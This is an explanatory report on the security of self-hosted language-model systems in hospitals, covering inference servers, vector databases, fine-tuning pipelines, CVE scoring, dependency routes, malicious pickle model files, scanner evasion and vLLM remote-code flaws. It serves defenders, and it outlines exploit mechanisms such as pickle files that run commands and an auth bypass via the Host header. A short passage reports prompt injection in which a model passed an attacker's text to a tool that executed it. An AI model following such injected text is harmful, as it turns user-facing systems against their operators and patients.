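# Security of self-hosted language models: open-source flaws in inference servers, vector databases and fine-tuning pipelines

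## The parts of a self-hosted language-model system and what they hold

A self-hosted, or on-premise, language model runs on machines controlled by the organisation using it, rather than in the data centre of a provider such as OpenAI or Google. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough graphics processors (GPUs) can download and run them. Most of the software for serving such a model, searching documents for it and training it further is also open source. Hospitals have a clear reason to self-host, because in many countries they are not allowed to send patient records to an outside model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now serves University Hospital Bonn, which has more than 10,000 employees. *The LLENS Platform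 for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that another has run inside the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital since 14 September 2026.

Consider a hospital group, invented for illustration but not far from these two. It serves a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to its doctors. On top of the model sits an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which the group trained on its own patient letters. A vector database holds 10 million passages cut from patient records, guidelines and manuals. At two bytes per parameter the base weights fill about 140 GB. (The Hokkaido model has about a trillion parameters, and its files, in a compressed number format, take up 595 GB.)

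### From question to answer

If a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to a contrast agent, the question first goes to a web front end, which consists of the chat page and the program behind it. Bonn uses Open WebUI and puts Nginx in front of it as a reverse proxy, a server that receives all requests and decides which to pass on. The front end stores user accounts and chat histories. It may also hold a credential for the hospital's central staff directory, which it uses to check logins.

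From there the question may pass through a gateway, a service that routes requests to models and holds the keys to them. LiteLLM is a common one. A gateway is useful once an organisation has several models or applications; a smaller deployment can leave the routing to the reverse proxy, as Bonn does. Every prompt passes through the gateway, but an attacker would probably gain more from the keys than from the prompts. Anyone who copies the keys can call each model in the hospital's name, including any commercial model for which the hospital has an account.

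This patient's file was not in the model's training data, so the application has to find the relevant passages first. An embedding model turns the question into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. A vector database, such as Qdrant, Milvus or Chroma, holds an embedding for every stored passage and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, q·p / (|q||p|) for a question q and a passage p, which approaches 1 as they point in the same direction. With 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, 10 million embeddings take up about 41 GB. The database usually stores the source text beside each embedding because the application needs the text itself, so anyone who obtains a copy of the database can read the records.

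Not every deployment needs a vector database, and a hospital that can do without one doesn't have to secure it. Enda and colleagues built their front end from Open WebUI and removed its vector store. Their model searches a directory tree of 7,954 files by matching strings, and rephrases the search when it finds nothing. It answered 97.2% of 180 questions written by the developers correctly, against 81.3% when it received only the ten best passages from a single keyword search. The comparison did not include vector search, and a few thousand files of guidelines and manuals are much easier to search than 10 million passages.

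The application now joins the question and the passages into one prompt and sends it to the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests. Bonn runs vLLM and Hokkaido runs SGLang; Ollama and llama.cpp are common on smaller machines. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such programs into components. A model loader reads the weights into memory at start-up. For each request, a parser processes the prompt and its settings, a job manager handles it alongside other users' requests, and an input processor cuts the text into tokens, the word pieces a model works on. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating calculations, the server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. If a model spans several machines, a communicator passes messages between them. Loggers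 record the server's activity. Any of these parts can have a flaw, and together they can access the weights, the adapter and the full text of every question in progress, including retrieved passages.

A self-hosted system can keep the text of an exchange after the model has answered. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) planted a random identifier in each prompt and then searched for it. They recovered prompts from the server's memory after the answer was complete, and found that the applications wrapped around the model could also keep prompts on disk as plain text. They tested consumer tools with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and for these two tests they assumed that the attacker already had a program running under the user's own account. A hospital server, with separate accounts and fewer stray programs, should be harder to search. The copies are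 still a concern in hospitals. Nowak and colleagues treat chat histories, prompts and server logs as data assets that need their own access controls, and Bonn's data protection officer required that chats be kept for no more than 30 days.

### From patient letters to an adapter

A separate set of programs, which most users never see, produces the adapter. The fictional group's training run has a real counterpart at University Hospital Erlangen. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, collected physician letters written between 2010 and 2023 in the hospital's radiation oncology department. They used 14,479 letters to train a model that writes the body of such a letter, from the salutation to the signatures, based on the patient's details and history. They left all the private information about patients and physicians in the letters. The pipeline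 therefore first holds many patients' data in one neatly formatted file.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most widely adopted of the less resource-intensive methods, keeps the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the adapted model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. Hou and colleagues set the rank r to 32. At that rank, if W₀ is a square matrix 8,192 wide, a plausible size for a 70-billion-parameter model, it has about 67 million entries, while B and A together have about 524,000, less than one per cent as many. By the same arithmetic, the hospital group's whole adapter would take up roughly a gigabyte.

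Anyone can download the base model, so a thief gains little from stealing the hospital's copy, though an intruder who altered it could change every answer. The adapter is more worth stealing because it exists nowhere else and its contents derive from patient letters. It is also small enough to copy over an ordinary internet connection in a minute or two.

The trainer is the program that reads the letters and computes the adapter, usually with the PyTorch library and sometimes with DeepSpeed on top. Staff often prepare the data and start the run from Jupyter, a web page that executes code. On larger sites, an orchestration platform such as Ray distributes the jobs across machines. The Erlangen run took about 58 hours on two GPUs. During a run this long, a trainer normally saves checkpoints, which are copies of the adapter and the optimiser's internal state, so that it can resume after a crash.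 The checkpoints go to an artifact store, shared storage that may also keep datasets and logs. MLflow is a typical program for managing one. The inference server then fetches the chosen adapter and loads it over the base model, so anyone who can write to the artifact store may be able to choose which model the hospital's doctors use.

For the hospital group, the map looks like this:

| Part | Typical open-source software | What it holds |
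|---|---|---|
| Web front end and reverse proxy | Open WebUI, Nginx | Accounts, chat histories, uploaded files, encryption keys, directory credentials |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Keys to internal and commercial models; prompts in transit |
| Vector database | Qdrant, Milvus, Chroma | 10 million embeddings, usually with the text of the passages |
| Inference server | vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp | Base weights, adapter, prompts and answers in memory |
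| Trainer and notebooks | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Jupyter | Patient letters, base weights, unfinished adapters, access tokens |
| Artifact store | MLflow | Checkpoints, finished adapters, copies of datasets, logs |
| Orchestration platform | Ray | Job definitions and, often, credentials for the other parts |
| Monitoring | Prometheus, Grafana | Usage and performance figures |

### What on-premise operation changes

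With local hosting, the hospital's text need not travel to a model provider, so the provider's retention rules no longer matter. Hou and colleagues write that local training and inference eliminate the risk of sharing data, but Nowak and colleagues argue more carefully and convincingly that local hosting alone does not rule out leakage through software flaws, misconfiguration or a compromised supplier. The threats they list include hidden code in model files, malware in open-source components, a break-in through the chat page and the theft of stored credentials. All of these threats apply even to a system that never contacts a cloud model.

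Self-hosting also makes the operator responsible for patching, authentication and monitoring, which a commercial provider would otherwise handle. The operator may be a small hospital IT department with no specialist in this software. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* reports that one German university hospital, with 322 users on its own platform, found the hardware expensive and the system engineering demanding.

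Makers of AI serving software tend to assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it, according to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy servers for studying attackers. Ray's dashboard has no login by design, and its documentation assumes a firewall around the cluster. Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the documented way to share it among several users opens it to the whole network.

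vLLM's *Security* page states that all communication between the machines of a multi-machine deployment is insecure by default, and that the operator must put those machines on an isolated network. An operator can set an API key, a shared password for programs, but the server requires it only for certain groups of web addresses. One address outside those groups gives access to the same inference functions without a key. The page recommends a reverse proxy that forwards requests only to the addresses users need. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* also recommends a reverse proxy for OpenVINO Model Server, another inference server, to provide encryption and user authorisation.

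There is a reasonable case for this design, since checks between machines slow the system down and one network boundary can protect many programs. PyTorch's developers left authorisation out of its distributed features for the sake of speed. But the boundary has to exist, and the operator may be wrong about where it lies. The Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) advisory *PYSEC-2026-567* concerns a vLLM service that moves cache data between machines. The developers meant it to listen only on a private network address that the operator specifies. The underlying PyTorch code listened on every network interface regardless, and an attacker who could reach the service could take control of the server. In a hospital group, the internal network may include ward computers, office laptops and contractors' machines. A service without a login is open to an intruder on any of them that can reach it.

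### Vulnerabilities, scores and catalogues

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. The CVE Program, which numbers publicly known flaws, uses a narrower definition, which NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page reproduces. It covers only weaknesses in the logic of software or hardware that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. A database that an administrator leaves open without a password is a vulnerability under NIST's definition, but it often has no CVE number because the code is working as intended. Not every bug is a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues collected 929 bugs from five inference engines and sorted them by symptom and cause. A bug that garbles a model's answers is a nuisance, and becomes a security problem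 only if an attacker can exploit the fault behind it.

The most serious common outcome is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run their own code on a machine over the network. Cloudflare's *What is remote code execution?* lists installing further malware and stealing data as typical uses. The attacker's code starts with the compromised program's permissions. On the hospital's inference server, it could read the adapter and the prompts in memory, and on the gateway it could read the keys.

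A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) is a typical example. It covers vLLM versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0, which contains the fix. In the affected versions, an attacker could use the main API without the key that the operator had set. The flaw came from the web-server software beneath vLLM and from one library's reliance on it. An operator needs to know from such a record which versions are affected, when the flaw matters (here, when the operator relies on vLLM's own key check) and which version fixes it.

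Many records also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD staff rate only the innate properties of a flaw, not its effect on a particular organisation. Where a vendor discloses no details, they assume the worst and assign 10.0.

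A severity score alone also may not show what kind of harm a flaw causes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), another vLLM advisory, is titled "Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment" and has a score of 7.5. According to the coded string beside the score, an attacker can easily exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or help from a user. The string lists the effect on confidentiality as none and the effect on availability as high, so the 7.5 reflects an interrupted service rather than the data exposure in the title. A hospital worried mainly about patient records would rank the flaw differently from one worried about downtime.

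The KEV catalogue, maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers have used or tried to use in real attacks. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. A listing is therefore strong evidence of danger, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety, because attackers may have used a flaw without anyone reporting it, or used an open service that never had a CVE number. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases how quickly US federal agencies must patch a flaw on four factors: whether it is in the catalogue, how exposed the machine is, whether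 attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they gain.

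## How flaws in open-source code reach a deployment

A CVE record names one program or library, and an operator who reads it has to work out whether their system contains it. This can be hard because the operator chose only a few of the system's components. If the system runs vLLM, for example, vLLM's developers chose others, and the developers of those libraries chose more. A dependency is outside code that a program needs. It is direct if the program names it and transitive if another dependency brings it in. Code can also enter a system without appearing on any list of dependencies. Most flaws that arrive in these ways are mistakes, but attackers also publish malicious packages.

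### Five routes into a system

vLLM can force a model's answer into a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. For this it uses XGrammar, a direct dependency. XGrammar kept a compiled version of every requested format in memory, without a limit. As GitLab's *CVE-2025-32381* (2025) explains, someone could send many small requests, each with a new format, until the server ran out of memory. The flaw interrupted the service but exposed no data. It affected vLLM from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.4, according to Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9*, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-32381* gives 0.1.18 as the fixed version of XGrammar itself.

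vLLM's web interface uses FastAPI, which is built on a small web framework called Starlette, so Starlette is a transitive dependency of vLLM. An expert at the security firm X41 D-Sec found a flaw in Starlette while auditing vLLM, according to *BADHOST* (2026) by OSTIF, which arranges reviews of open-source software and managed this audit. Starlette rebuilt the address of each request partly from the Host header, a field in which the sender names the site it wants, without first checking that field. A malformed value could make the rebuilt address differ from the one the server acted on. If a program used the rebuilt address to decide whether a request needed a password, an attacker could get in without one. The Starlette flaw caused the flaw in vLLM's key check that GitLab's advisory database lists as CVE-2026-48746. Other programs built on Starlette need version 1.0.1 of the framework, according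 to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*.

Python packages may also include compiled libraries written in other languages, a practice that developers call vendoring. Pillow, a widely used image library, can include a copy of FreeType, which draws fonts. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of Pillow up to 11.1.0 as affected by a FreeType flaw, CVE-2025-27363. A hospital that installs Pillow could therefore have the flaw without choosing to install FreeType. Only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages included such libraries, but through dependencies they affected 28% of PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Video decoders can enter an inference server in the same way.

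A developer may instead copy code from another project. The copy keeps the original's flaws but not its name or version number, so a later fix to the original may never reach it. Developers of inference servers have copied unsafe messaging code, built on the ZeroMQ library, from one another's projects. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a tool for finding such copies. The tool's developers proposed 400 fixes to 284 projects, which had accepted 75 of them when the paper appeared.

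Developers can also repeat a flaw without copying code. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning program, loaded adapters from any location a user gave, and a malicious adapter could run code on the machine (CVE-2025-53002). Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, found the same flaw in ms-swift, a fine-tuning program with different code. LLaMA-Factory passed the location directly to the loading function, while ms-swift put it into a command that started another program. A tool that compares code or traces direct function calls could miss the similarity. Among 251 public flaws in 18 AI infrastructure projects, Dong and colleagues found several that were repeated this way, including unsafe model loading, which occurred nine times in five projects.

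Operating-system packages usually arrive in a container image, which bundles a program with the parts of the operating system it needs. The vendor Chainguard's page for one vLLM image, *lmcache-vllm-openai*, lists a high-severity flaw in glibc, the C library most Linux programs rely on, and other flaws in SQLite and Perl. Updating vLLM alone would fix none of these, so the operator needs a rebuilt image. Several studies reviewed in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) found that most flaws in container images come from outdated packages.

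### What a scan of declared packages misses

The simplest scanners read a project's list of dependencies and look up each entry in a database of known flaws, so how much they find depends on the list. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) explains that a project file names only direct dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions, while a lock file records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. When given lock files, two common tools, Syft and Trivy, produced identical lists that included every package in those files. The test compared the lists with the same lock files, so it shows that the tools read the files correctly, but not that the files name everything in the program. Only 23 of the 243 Python repositories in the sample had a lock file.

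Even a perfect lock file omits the copy of FreeType bundled in Pillow, copied code and glibc. In a white paper for the Python Software Foundation, Larson (2025) uses the term "phantom dependency" for software that packaging metadata, manifests and lock files all omit. In the 2025 conference talk *Phantom Dependencies*, Larson advises using pip-audit, a scanner for Python packages, only on projects written purely in Python.

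Scanning the finished container image adds the operating-system packages and finds Python packages that exist only inside the image. The latter matter because, as OSTIF warns, language-model tools often come with their own copy of Starlette. Bundled native libraries are still hard to scan accurately. Linux distributors often fix an old version of a library without changing its main version number, so a scanner that relies on that number reports flaws that have already been fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four existing tools on 217 bundled libraries, though they tested one tool on only some of them. The tools found between 49% and 88% of the flaws, and about two thirds or more of their alarms were false. The researchers' own tool, which traces each library to the exact package it came from, scored almost perfectly, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy because the same tracing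 method supplied the correct answers for 188 of the libraries.

| Route | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependency | XGrammar in vLLM | Scan of a project file or lock file |
| Transitive dependency | Starlette in vLLM, through FastAPI | Scan of a lock file or of the installed packages |
| Bundled native library | FreeType in Pillow | Scan of the compiled files, often with many false alarms |
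| Copied or repeated code | Adapter loading in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift | Review or comparison of the code itself |
| Operating-system package | glibc in a vLLM image | Scan of the container image |

### Present, reachable and exploitable

A scanner's report normally means that a flaw is present, meaning that the system contains an affected version. The flaw is reachable if the running program can call the faulty code. It is exploitable if an attacker can also get the input that triggers it past any logins and proxies and do harm.

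Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* applies these distinctions to several Red Hat products that contain Starlette. In one model server, the faulty code is not reachable. A set of training images includes Starlette as a dependency of MLflow, but MLflow only sends measurements to another machine and accepts no requests. OpenShift Lightspeed accepts requests but checks logins without using the rebuilt address. Red Hat rates the flaw's impact on all three as low. vLLM's key check relied on the rebuilt address, so an attacker could exploit the flaw there.

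Starlette's severity score is accordingly 6.5, while vLLM's is 9.1. OSTIF complains that Starlette's own advisory severely understates the harm to programs built on the library. The complaint is fair as a warning to operators, but a single score cannot reflect how every program uses the library.

The hospital group's exposure would also depend on its network. According to OSTIF, Nginx by default rejects the malformed header used in OSTIF's demonstration, so an attack sent through the hospital's reverse proxy would probably fail. An intruder on a ward computer with a direct connection to vLLM could bypass the proxy.

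Many flaws that are present are not reachable. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 reported flaws in 16 repositories by hand and confirmed only nine, mostly because the programs never used the faulty code. The sample is too small to yield a general rate, and it included no inference servers. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 3,831 packages that required a version of another package containing a vulnerable native library, and found a path to the faulty code in 312. For Pillow and FreeType, they found one in 104 of 3,424 packages.

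A finding that code is unreachable can be wrong. The usual method is to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which, without running the program, but Python determines many calls only at run time. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) reports a comparison in which PyCG, a call-graph tool, found 49% of the calls that 39 projects made when they ran. Most of the missing calls involved Python's built-in types, so the shortfall for calls between packages may be smaller. Still, Alexopoulos and colleagues relied on PyCG, so their figure of 312 may be too low. Operators can reasonably use reachability to decide which updates to install first, but a finding that code is unreachable is a weak reason to skip an update altogether.

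### Vulnerable versions in 52 model repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, measured how often flawed packages appear in code published with language models. They searched the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source models and found 482 imported packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. The Snyk vulnerability database listed 890 flaws in these packages, including flaws in versions the repositories did not use. Of 33 repositories with dependency files, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known flaw.

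When a file allows a flawed version of a dependency, the installer may still choose one without the flaw. For example, if the file specifies version 2.0 or later and only 2.0 is flawed, the installer will normally fetch a newer version. An exact requirement allows only one version, and 19.8% of the exact requirements specified a vulnerable one. *PyPitfall* (2025) found that, of 378,573 packages on PyPI, 4,655 (1.2%) require a vulnerable version of some dependency, and another 141,044 (37%) allow one but don't require it.

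Half of the 890 flaws were disclosed more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. These figures do not show whether any attacker knew of a flaw before its disclosure. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws by disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

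The 25-day delay may reflect the release schedule of one project, the older machine-learning framework TensorFlow, more than the field as a whole. By the study's percentages, roughly 250 flaws were fixed after disclosure, about 115 of them low-severity. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws.

Across the whole dataset, TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server configuration tool Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. An operator needs none of the three to run vLLM. The repositories date on average from 2021, and they hold model and training code rather than the inference servers that organisations now use. A hospital that downloads a model's weights and serves them with vLLM may never install the packages listed in the model's repository. Liu, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a project may include a package without calling its flawed function.

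The study is better evidence of poor maintenance in research code. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. Half of the recorded package upgrades came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but that figure leaves out the repositories that never upgraded.

### Ordinary weaknesses in new software

A more recent study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), covers software closer to the hospital group's. The researchers searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "vllm" and "milvus". They found 295 advisories on 133 packages and sorted the packages by hand. Eighty-four, including vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, including Milvus, often support such systems, and 33 have little to do with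 them.

Most advisories carry a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code, was the most common, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization followed with 22 each. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects, and some formats can run code when they are loaded. Operating-system command injection, which has a separate label, had 19 cases, as did cross-site scripting, which puts an attacker's code into a web page that others view. Path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder, had 18. These counts include the 35 advisories on packages with little connection to language models.

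Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type peculiar to language models, but their method was unlikely to reveal one, because CWE labels describe known kinds of mistake and do not record the model's role. They therefore also classified a random sample of 100 advisories on the more relevant packages, using a list of risks specific to language-model applications. Eighteen involved prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what a model does. In some of these cases, the model passed the attacker's text to a tool, which ran it as a command. The route through the model was new, but the final mistake was ordinary command injection, which programmers have long known how to prevent.

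By contrast, Liu, Hu and colleagues had found 262 flaws that could interrupt a service and only 29 labelled as arbitrary code execution. TensorFlow probably explains much of the difference. For an organisation that runs vLLM or LiteLLM, the advisory study is the better guide, and it gives more reason to worry about intruders running their own code. About one in five of its advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. In those cases an operator could only restrict access to the component, change how the system used it or remove it.

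## Loading a model: files and repositories that can run code

A model is also a dependency, although package lists don't include it. The hospital group would probably download its base model from Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. The download is a repository, a folder of files with a version history. Some of these files can contain programs, which an inference server may run before it answers any questions.

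To load a model, the server fetches the repository or finds a copy on disk. It then reads the configuration, which describes the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. If the architecture is new, the configuration may point to custom Python code, which the server imports. The server then reads the weights into memory. It also reads the chat template, a short script that joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and any earlier messages into one text for the model to continue.

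| Step | Typical files | How an attacker's code could run |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the repository | All of them | Nothing runs yet, but a file altered here can do harm later |
| Read the configuration | config.json | The file can name code or functions for the server to load |
| Import custom Python | Files whose names begin with modeling_, configuration_ or tokenization_ | Python runs the code on import |
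| Read the weights | Pickle, safetensors or GGUF files | A pickle file can call functions; a malformed file can exploit a memory error in the parser |
| Read and apply the chat template | A tokenizer file, or a field in a GGUF file | A template can reach Python functions if the server does not restrict it |

### Pickle and PyTorch's restricted mode

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small stack machine inside Python. Most instructions build plain values, such as numbers and lists, and put them on the stack. Others look up a Python function by name, or take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back on the stack.

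Pickle files can contain function calls because plain values are not enough to restore every object. A class can define a method that returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file when a program saves the object, and Python calls the function when another program loads the file. For a matrix of weights, the function might read numbers from disk, but pickle does not check what it does. An attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the file. Trainers also use pickle for checkpoints, and some inference servers use it for messages between machines.

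Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered their models only as pickle. The risk is lower for large language models, since the developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 published their weights in a safer format, but some people who fine-tune and republish these models add a pickle file containing their training settings.

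The safer format is safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the weights follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads the file correctly does not run any code from it.

PyTorch's developers could not simply drop pickle, because so many existing models use it. They added a restricted loading mode, weights_only, in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6. The mode blocks any function outside a short list needed to rebuild weights. When Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, it blocked all the malicious ones, but also 95 of the harmless ones.

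Whether an operator can keep the mode on depends largely on the type of model. In the test, all 76 models that used sentence_transformers, a popular library for embedding models, loaded with the mode on, but none of the 14 models for PyAnnote, a speech-processing library, did. A hospital could therefore keep the mode on for document search but find that it blocks a dictation tool. Some libraries turn the mode off for the user. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, analyses a library's source code and permits only the functions its models need. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, and it loaded 201 of the harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's mode.

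An attacker could craft a model that ran commands even when loaded in the restricted mode, with weights_only switched on (CVE-2025-32434). Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fixed version. PyTorch's documentation had described loading in this mode as safe (OSV, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*), so careful operators had reason to rely on it.

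Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, corrupted memory instead of calling a forbidden function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the mode let files apply dictionary instructions to other objects and did not properly check declared sizes against the data in the file. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version. Both flaws were errors in enforcing the restriction, but loading pickle files without the restriction is still far more dangerous.

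### How well scanners find malicious models

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious content, and an operator can run similar tools before loading a model. Most of these tools read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and check the functions it references against a list. PickleScan and ModelScan look for functions known to be dangerous, while Fickling flags any function outside a list of approved ones. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors its system calls, so the operator has to run ModelTracer on an isolated machine.

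For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models to evade detection tools. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic.

| Scanner | Missed, Kellas and colleagues | Missed, Pradhan and colleagues | False alarms, Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | 3,000 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 3,000 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
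| Fickling | Not tested | 0 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| ModelTracer | 40 of 84 | 319 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

ModelScan did well on the first set and failed completely on the second, as expected of a tool that looks for known dangerous functions. Fickling's perfect detection is of little use because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. ModelTracer raises an alarm when a model starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It missed many of the 84 because their code only read or wrote files. It did better on the models built by Pradhan and colleagues, probably because those mostly did things it monitors.

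A longer list of dangerous functions would not solve the problem, because ordinary Python libraries contain many functions that call dangerous ones indirectly. In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use, and even the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. They also found 22 ways that common machine-learning libraries end up loading pickle, 19 of which no scanner covered.

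Pradhan and colleagues also report a way to bypass PyTorch's restricted mode, which let through 961 of 1,000 models in one group. The victim must first install a malicious package that replaces a standard Python class on the list of permitted functions. Installing a Python package can itself run code, so an attacker who got that far would hardly need the model. The result is stronger evidence of the danger of following a stranger's installation instructions than of a weakness in the mode.

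A scanner's warning is worth investigating, but a clean result is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. Malicious models seem to be rare. One search of hundreds of thousands of Hugging Face models, using a tool called MalHug, found 91, though the true number is probably higher because scanners miss so much.

### Custom Python and trust_remote_code

Safetensors cannot describe a new kind of layer, so developers who invent one often publish Python code with the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many inference servers use, has a setting called trust_remote_code. If it is set to true, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the permissions of the program that loads the model. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, contained a Python file that defined the model's configuration. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study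 on Remote Code Execution* that some developers misread the setting as permission to load only descriptive data.

Researchers counted 36,697 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face, 1.74% of the total. Nearly two thirds of these were for text generation, so an organisation that runs language models is more likely to encounter custom code than the overall figure suggests. The researchers searched for known signs of malware and found no clear evidence of malicious code; most of the matches came from file formats and checks for virtual machines. Most custom code is probably not malicious, but its author, or anyone who steals the author's account, can change it, and none of the five model stores in the study isolates it while it runs.

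### Incomplete repairs in vLLM

vLLM leaves trust_remote_code off unless the operator turns it on. Between December 2025 and March 2026, its developers disclosed three flaws that let a repository's code run anyway.

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in how vLLM handled auto_map, a configuration entry that names the Python classes a model needs. vLLM's configuration class for the Nemotron Nano VL model family followed this entry regardless of the trust_remote_code setting. As NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* explains, an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose auto_map entry pointed to malicious code in a second repository. Someone who read every file in the first repository would have found no malicious code. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1.

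Another part of vLLM also read auto_map. When choosing the code for a model, it loaded the classes named in every entry, again without checking the setting, according to Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization*. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, affects versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0. The code ran at start-up, before the server accepted any requests, so API keys and a reverse proxy would not have helped. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) adds that the model could come from a local directory, so an intruder who could write to the hospital's shared model folder could have exploited the flaw without using Hugging Face.

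After both repairs, the model files for NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, which accept images as well as text, still loaded some components with trust_remote_code fixed to true, regardless of the setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that the earlier repairs missed these calls because they were on different code paths. It lists versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 as affected and 0.18.0 as fixed.

OSV lists this flaw as CVE-2026-27893, but it also has a second identifier, CVE-2026-4944. The record for CVE-2026-4944, reproduced by Rapid7, describes the same two files and calls the flaw an incomplete fix of the earlier ones, but names only version 0.14.1. An operator who read only that record might wrongly conclude that 0.15.0 was safe. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* says the flaw mainly affects deployments that load these two model types. It advises operators to load only trusted models and to block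 access to untrusted repositories.

In June 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-41523. A model's configuration can name an activation function, a small calculation applied to a layer's output. vLLM used Python's assert statement to restrict which functions a configuration could name. An assert stops the program if a condition is false, but Python skips assert statements in optimised mode. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140* (2026), vLLM had no other control at this point. In optimised mode, a malicious configuration could therefore run code on the server. NVD lists all versions before 0.22.0 as affected, but only servers running Python in optimised mode were exposed.

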